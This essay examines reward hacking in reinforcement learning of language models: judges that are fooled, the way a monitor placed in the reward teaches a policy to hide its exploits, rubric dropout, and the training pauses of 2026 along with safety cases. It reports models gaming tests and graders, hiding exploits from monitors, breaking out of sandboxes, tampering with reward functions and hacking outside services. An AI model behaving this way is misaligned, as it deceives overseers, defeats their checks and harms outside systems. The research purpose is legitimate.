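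Tests that reject correct attempts increase the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. If tests reject half of the correct attempts in the earlier example, one correct attempt passes for every wrong one, and the wrong share of rewarded attempts rises from a third to a half. If the tests reject every correct attempt, an exploit is the only way to earn the reward. This weakens the optimistic argument that such tests err on the safe side because training doesn't reinforce a wrong rejection as it does a wrong acceptance.

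A better reply is that people were able to find these flaws. SWE-bench Verified reuses tests that programmers wrote for their own projects, before anyone thought of training models against them. A company that expects models to exploit its tests can design them to resist this, try to exploit them before training, and discard any it can't repair.

### Judges that reason before they score

Where no test can check the work, a language model usually acts as the verifier, and an obvious improvement is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using Gao and colleagues' design. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some of these judges gave a score at once,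 and others learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning to reason first. The researchers then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

With judges that didn't reason, the proxy reward rose to nearly the maximum of 9 while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak, but every policy ended up exploiting its judge, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

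With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, and it rose faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. This was success by the method's own standard, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had stopped doing what users asked. The responses instead misled both the judge and gpt-oss-120b about what a good response would be. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they read from one of these policies.

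The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several much larger models. A reference score from a stronger language model can therefore rise along with the proxy while quality collapses, and in this case people noticed the collapse only because they read the output.

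Reasoning judges can also need at least as much compute as the policy, because they have to read and reason about every rollout. In these runs, 32 Nvidia A100 chips trained the policy and another 32 ran the judge for about 120 hours, or about 3,800 GPU-hours for judging alone. A judge that compared responses in pairs made training about six times slower, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rollouts.

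### When the better judge trains the worse policy

A judge that agrees more often with the reference often doesn't train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show this most directly in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained judges of creative writing. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. It labelled pairs of stories for smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the judges gave only a verdict, and the other half reasoned first.

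On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies with an online form of direct preference optimization, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt and the judge picks the better one. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak score from the reference. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which such a lead means winning about two games in three. By the end of the run, policies trained by reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, and the others had fallen 60.

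Even among versions of the same judge, accuracy was a poor guide to how strong a policy the judge would train. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the stronger policy.

The natural explanation is that accuracy on a fixed set measures a judge on ordinary stories, while training exposes it to whatever stories the policy finds that it overrates. Raychev and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They also trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The reference was itself a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. In a small check with a different Qwen3 model, the policies from verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. High ratings also hid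 a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the best verdict-only policy's stories began with the same line.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with reasoning judges ahead under the gold standard, but the difference may come from how the judges were trained. When they trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold standard's written reasoning, policies exploited them much as they exploited the judges that didn't reason. The reasoning judges in the creative writing study had also been trained by reinforcement learning alone. Copying the gold standard's reasoning may have helped a judge agree with it on unfamiliar responses, including when the gold standard was wrong.

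In both experiments, agreement on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of what would happen in training. One of Liu and colleagues' judges, which used written rubrics without reasoning, agreed with the gold standard slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policy trained with it still ended in the familiar decline.

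The best argument for optimism is that developers can choose judges by the policies they produce, as the comparison of checkpoints suggests. Larger judges also helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's best ratings by about 160 points, nearly as much as doubling the size of the policy. Choosing judges by their policies requires a training run for each candidate and a trustworthy reference, and a policy that can fool the reference will make the wrong judge look best.

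### Rounds of attack and repair

Developers can also train a verifier against attacks by searching for outputs that score well without being good, correcting the verifier, and searching again. Rajan did a small version of this search, in which extra rounds of attack raised the count of exploitable tasks from 9 to 14. EvolveCoder, a project that Rajan cites, repeatedly hardens test suites against adversarial patches.

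Closing only the most common exploits can be enough if the policy sometimes solves the task honestly. Suppose it does so in 2% of attempts and also has three exploits, which appear in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. At first, 36% of rewarded attempts are exploits. Closing the most common exploit cuts that share to 5%, and closing the next cuts it to 0.5%. The rarest can stay open, because honest solutions outnumber it 200 to 1. But on a task the policy never solves honestly, every rewarded attempt is an exploit as long as any exploit remains open.

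Repairing a verifier fails when the exploit is harder to recognize than to produce. Liu and colleagues had given the judge rules against the misleading responses they saw in early trials. When the policies found a new version, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still didn't detect it. With a test suite, researchers can at least rerun the patch that exploited it and confirm that the patch now fails.

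Training against a detector can also teach a policy to hide its exploits. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a language model that read a policy's written reasoning caught exploits in coding tasks better than a monitor that saw only the policy's actions. When the researchers made the language model's judgment part of the reward, the policy learned to exploit the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to the survey, refreshing a reward model with new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

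Developers can avoid teaching concealment by keeping the monitor out of the reward and using it to find environments that need repair, which is roughly what Anthropic's environment review does. The policy then gets no direct reward for fooling the monitor. Some pressure toward concealment remains, because only the exploits that the monitor misses stay in the training mix.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

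A less resource-intensive approach leaves the verifier's mistakes in place but makes them harder to learn. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that a rubric rewards the same criteria at every step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Their method ignores a random part of the rubric, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, each time it scores a prompt. It uses the same reduced rubric for all rollouts of a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

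Dropping criteria at random doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average. With ten equal criteria and half of them dropped, "well-organized" counts half as often but for a fifth of the score instead of a tenth. But dropout adds more noise to a lead that depends on fewer criteria. Suppose one rollout beats the rest of its group on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another beats the rest on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. Under 50% dropout, both have an expected lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first rollout and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore reinforced less reliably than an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

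They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and scored the results on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score in the run | Average score late in the run (steps 400–600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (HealthBench-Hard) | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
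| Medical (HealthBench-Hard) | about half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science (ResearchQA) | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science (ResearchQA) | about half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks but slowed the decline after them. A gap between the runs with and without dropout remained when the researchers extended training from about 1.3 to two passes through the data. On the science benchmark, the ordinary run had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the run with half the criteria dropped had still fallen 16.4. This is the expected result of a method that adds noise to an exploit's reward without lowering its average.

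The medical gains are less certain than they look, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, which they trained twice with the same dropout settings. One run averaged 26.2 late in training and the other 23.1, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2. Those two dropout runs differed by more than any medical gain in the study. The science results are firmer, because every dropout run beat its control at all three model sizes.

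The method adds almost no computation, because the judge still grades the full rubric in a single call and the training code then discards part of the result. Dropping too many criteria can hurt, and dropping 60% gave slightly worse results than dropping none. The method also works poorly when several criteria say the same thing. If two near-duplicates each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are gone only a quarter of the time, and a response that exploits them still earns reward the rest of the time. Dropping similar criteria together added a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs.

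### Work that no check covers

All these routes improve checks only on properties that somebody has thought to specify. A version of the median function could satisfy a complete formal specification and still be unreadable, slow or inconsistent with the surrounding code. METR found in 2025 that AI agents' patches to open-source projects often passed the maintainers' tests but weren't fit to merge, because of missing tests and documentation or poor code quality. More training against the same tests doesn't reward a policy for fixing these problems, and they may get worse if untidy code is quicker to produce.

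Developers can respond by turning parts of design quality into checks. A program can measure running time, count duplicated code or enforce a style. Developers can also test whether a second model can add a feature to the finished code, which rewards code that others can build on. Each new check covers more of what developers want but also adds something to exploit. For example, a limit on function length rewards splitting a clear function into several obscure ones.

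Much other work has no answer key. People disagree about what makes a good story, a fair summary of a dispute or sound advice to a friend, so even a perfect judge would need someone to decide whose standard to apply. A forecast, business plan or treatment proposal can turn out right or wrong, but finding out may take years, which is too long for a training run that needs millions of scored rollouts.

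A more defensible version of the optimistic case is that a developer can apply most of the compute where proofs and hard test suites are available, and train everything else lightly, close to the base model, as in the years of weak optimization. It is uncertain whether the heavily trained skills would then improve the rest. If Ord is right that they mostly don't, the work that is hardest to check would also improve the least.

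## Will exploitation become the limit on scaling?

Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 million rollouts, enough good tasks for 60 million, and safety reviewers who will approve up to 80 million. The supply of tasks limits the run. More chips would not help, but more tasks would, up to the reviewers' limit. Exploitation becomes the limit only if the company has compute and tasks to spare, its reviewers would allow a longer run, the model still has room to improve, and flaws in the verifiers keep it from improving.

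A developer with a good reference score can often tell which limit a run has reached:

| Binding constraint | What the developer sees | What would bring more gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Proxy reward and reference score are both still rising when the budget runs out | More chips or cheaper rollouts |
| Good tasks | The policy passes nearly all of its remaining tasks, or nearly none | New tasks of suitable difficulty |
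| Falling returns | Both scores level off on suitable tasks | A larger model or a better recipe |
| Exploitation | The proxy reward rises while the reference score stalls or falls | A repaired verifier |
| Safety | Both scores rise, but the developer stops the run or withholds the model | Better conduct, monitoring or containment |

Exploitation overlaps with other limits on scaling because it can contribute to a shortage of tasks or chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld flagged environments from training until their owners had fixed them, so exploitation was partly responsible for shrinking its supply of tasks. Monitoring a model's conduct also uses compute that could have gone into training.

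### Lost gains and unsafe gains

Exploitation could limit scaling in two ways, which need different evidence. A model could stop improving if it earns its extra reward only through exploits. It could also keep improving but become unsafe to train further, if exploitation teaches it behavior that its developer can't accept.

Gains have shrunk in some small experiments. Under the weak verifier in the Scale AI runs, the policy lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench while the training reward kept rising. The leading companies have reported nothing comparable, and OpenAI's recent results suggest the opposite. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws and writing attacks that use them, with fewer tokens. Astra also made no attempt to attack the surrounding systems in a test where Sol often did. OpenAI attributes the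 better conduct to work at several stages, from pretraining to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning.

Ability therefore rose between these two models while measured misconduct fell. The comparison is limited because OpenAI built the test around a known failure and hasn't said how much reinforcement learning compute either model used.

The evidence that exploitation can make a capable model dangerous comes largely from one model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments. Either an earlier training run had exploited these environments or reviewers had found that a model could. Anthropic tested the model in simulated security incidents, with another language model making up the result of every command. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, and attack both internal and outside systems.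 It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. All 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment shows what concentrated exposure can do, but not what share of flawed environments would be too high in an ordinary training mix.

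A company whose model stops improving has an immediate reason to fix its verifiers. But if the model keeps improving while behaving worse, the company must give up further gains to stop scaling, and its competitors may continue. In that case, whether exploitation limits scaling depends on the standards companies set for themselves as well as on the training.

### Forecasts that exploitation will get worse

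In autumn 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside systems. It wrote that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance", citing its August post. The evidence in that post mostly concerns how many environments people had to vet. A more capable model may also find subtler exploits, but the post has no measurements of this. Anthropic's statement is about the difficulty of reducing reward hacking, and doesn't predict that exploitation will halt scaling.

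Højmark and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading laboratory is scaling reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising the situation they are in. In one of their examples, a user asked a checkpoint from late in a capability training run for a random odd number. Stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

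They also suspect that reward-seeking is hard to train away, because punishing misconduct may only teach a model more about what graders punish. If so, increased reward-seeking would probably cause safety problems before it stopped capability gains. A reward-seeking model can keep learning from sound verifiers even as its good results on conduct tests become less informative.

The most direct claim about scaling is in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around April 2025. It calls exploitation "one of the bottlenecks slowing down continued RL scaling" and predicts that exploitation will become more common as companies do more large-scale reinforcement learning and train more agents. The post offers two explanations:

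- Reinforcement learning may reward habits that lead to exploits, such as persistence, trying unlikely solutions when nothing better is available, and thinking about how the work will be scored.
- Difficult exploits need ability, so models should start to carry them out once they are capable enough.

The record since then is mixed. METR had found that o3 attempted exploits in 1–2% of its runs on two sets of tasks. It later saw unusually frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra then did much better than Sol on OpenAI's tests. Developers kept scaling, including Cursor with its 20-fold increase, so exploitation may have slowed them but didn't stop them.

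None of these forecasts gives a probability that exploitation will become the limit, or a year or amount of compute at which it would, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. Forecasts about other possible limits have been somewhat more specific. Epoch AI gave a rough date by which reinforcement learning would catch up with pretraining, and Ord expected cheap scaling to end after about one more tenfold increase.

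### The incentive to fix it

The LessWrong post that calls exploitation a bottleneck also gives a reason not to worry about it. Companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of exploitation because it makes their models less usable and slows their scaling. A customer who asks for a bug fix and gets code that special-cases the test will notice when the program fails. Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained on social media that it regularly exploited tests when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic started building its monitoring tools because of that model.

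The incentive weakens when nobody notices the exploit. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built an agent to speed up programs for Nvidia chips without changing their results. Its evaluation script ran the original program, then the new one, and compared their outputs. One new program did no calculation and reused the original's answer, which was still in memory. Sakana missed this, and independent researchers found it after the company released the agent and its programs.

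The LessWrong post also warns that some companies may settle for quick fixes, such as training away the exploits they can see without checking for ones that are harder to detect. A model that gives advice or does research could then produce work that is convincing but wrong, and customers might take a long time to find out. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to expect companies to deal with exploitation that stops capability gains, because stalled progress shows up in products, but it offers less protection against hidden misconduct in a model that is still improving.

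If exploitation is a bottleneck, fixing it would speed up AI development, as the post acknowledges. The company would then run into its next limit.

### Tasks and returns may run out first

Barber and Denain call the creation of good tasks "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". Training uses up tasks; for example, according to one of their interviewees, a developer might start with some tasks the policy never passes, some it passes 5% of the time and some it passes 30% of the time. As the policy improves, it begins to solve the hardest group, and the developer might discard a task for a harder one once the policy passes it about 70% of the time.

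Under the formula for pass/fail rewards, raising the pass rate from 3% to 70% multiplies the odds of passing by about 75. A run with enough compute to do this for one batch of tasks needs another batch to keep improving. Runs with more compute therefore need more tasks, and the new tasks must be harder than the ones they replace.

Discarding tasks by pass rate can also concentrate exploitation. The policy soon learns the tasks it can solve honestly, and the developer removes them. The tasks it rarely solves stay longest, and an exploit would make up a large share of their passes. Developers can reduce this risk by dropping tasks that can't be solved. One founder said that a 0% pass rate is a warning sign unless a second person has solved the task without the answer.

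Exploitation explains only part of the shortage. Barber and Denain's interviewees also described carelessly built website copies that are too buggy to use, and said it is hard to make sure contractors don't have language models do their work. Mathematics tasks are easy to produce, but one founder said that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Perfect verifiers would solve none of these problems, but they would make good tasks cheaper to build, because builders now test graders against exploits over many rounds.

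Falling returns could also limit scaling before exploitation does. If Ord's conversion rate holds, a company may decide that the next tenfold increase costs more than it is worth, even if it has sound verifiers and plenty of tasks. As of early 2026, people building environments pointed to task supply more than to any other limit. However, many of Barber and Denain's sources sold environments or worked closely with people who did, which gave them a commercial reason to describe tasks as scarce.

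### Training for good conduct

Developers might also offset exploitation by training models on good conduct during the same run. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They created realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, admitting uncertainty and openness to correction under pressure. In some, the model has to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. The researchers mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and amount of reinforcement learning compute.

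The model that had trained partly on conduct did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered reward hacking, deception and health advice. If the extra material had made no difference, we would expect it to do better on about 26 by chance. However, the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they aren't 53 independent tests.

In another experiment, the conduct material came only from conversations about health, yet the model improved on tests in unrelated areas, including reward hacking. This matters because a developer can't write training examples against exploits that nobody has discovered, and wouldn't need to if good conduct transfers from one area to another.

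The trained model was also better than the baseline at resisting prompts that urged it to adopt a harmful persona. A further test, in which the trained model and a comparison model were both fine-tuned on bad medical advice, is harder to interpret because the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

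They call their results an early proof of concept. They didn't vary the total amount of reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether a small share of conduct material would still be enough after a tenfold increase. Højmark and colleagues' objection also applies to the benchmark scores, since a model may have learned what graders of conduct like to see. Measuring the grader gap in both models would help settle this.

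Similarly, Anthropic found that environments designed to train good conduct can substantially reduce both exploitation and reward-seeking, and that adding more of them made its models less likely to explain away evidence that they were acting on real systems. Each company measured the improvement in its own models.

### What stopped training in 2026

Several training runs stopped in 2026, so the forecasts can be compared with companies' stated reasons. OpenAI explained its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and in *Path to Astra* two weeks later. It had described an earlier problem with one model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, covers a further pause in late September. Anthropic described its measures on 31 August.

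| What stopped | For how long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its production environments | About a month from April | Exploitable and broken environments were outpacing review, and some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought |
| OpenAI: internal use of a model for long-running tasks | Until it restored limited access, by 20 July | The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed |
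| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same developments, and the need for stricter safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Weak containment and monitoring, which its own incidents had exposed |
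| OpenAI: training of its latest models | From late September | Reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly |

Only the first row lists exploitation as a stated reason, and in that case Anthropic froze changes to its environments, which isn't the same as halting all training. The other five pauses were about models acting outside their limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also links OpenAI's pause to the July incident, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

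In its August post, OpenAI listed reward hacking with deception and unauthorized access as behaviour that will create increasingly serious risk. It said it was working to reduce the exploitation of rewards and graders in training its most capable models, but it doesn't say that exploitation in training caused the attack or the pause.

The attack resembled exploitation in one respect. It took place during a security evaluation, and OpenAI later turned the evaluation's hardest tasks into what it describes as a test of cheating. But cheating on an evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, and it doesn't show that the model learned to cheat from training on flawed verifiers.

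Anthropic goes further in connecting the two, hypothesizing that its incidents were at least partly related to its failure to remove every flawed environment from training. It also says that cheating in training isn't the sole cause. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic looked for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. This kind of reasoning did appear in training transcripts, but its rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. The test covered only biased reasoning, so it doesn't show whether exploitation contributed to the models' recklessness.

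The two companies also presented their decisions differently. According to Axios, Anthropic said a few days before OpenAI announced its pause that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By the end of August, it had disclosed its partial pause, during which it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape an environment. It adjusted the classifier so that training wouldn't teach models to evade it. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

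### How much the pauses cost

A short pause only slightly reduces a company's growth in compute. If compute for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected, a two-week delay leaves a company with about 5% less compute than it would have had. Monitoring uses compute continuously, and OpenAI puts the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Even if a run consisted entirely of monitored inference, a fixed compute budget would still allow 83% as many rollouts. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a tenfold increase in compute raised AIME scores by 16 to 17 points, so the reduction in rollouts would lower the score by about 1.3 points.

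Staff time is also limited. In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

A requirement that a company can't yet meet holds it back far more than a fixed delay does. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar distinction when she welcomed the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports her argument that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard. A two-week pause ends on schedule whether or not anyone has solved the problem. If a run can't resume until the developer has evidence of safety, the speed of safety work determines how fast scaling can proceed.

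### Conditions for continuing a run

OpenAI moved toward such a standard on 28 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI's new abilities make such arguments hard to construct.

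The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the first line of defence in OpenAI's guidelines is to avoid rewarding exploits during training. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit an environment, and keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and also call for secure sandboxes and live monitoring.

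*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the decision would work. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect.

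Under rules like these, a serious exploit could stop a training run even if the model was still improving. The safety case would also have to cover escapes, evaluation awareness and the reliability of monitoring, so exploitation would be one of several reasons for a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Its own staff would write and review the safety cases, so how well the rules work depends on whether its leaders are willing to use the veto.

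OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Its examples are a pause in internal training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards. This is the clearest published evidence that safety was limiting a leading developer at the end of 2026. OpenAI traces the stronger requirements to the Hugging Face incident, and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

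Competition can make such limits harder to keep. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for companies to coordinate their pace. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on thresholds that none would cross without showing adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to pass it.
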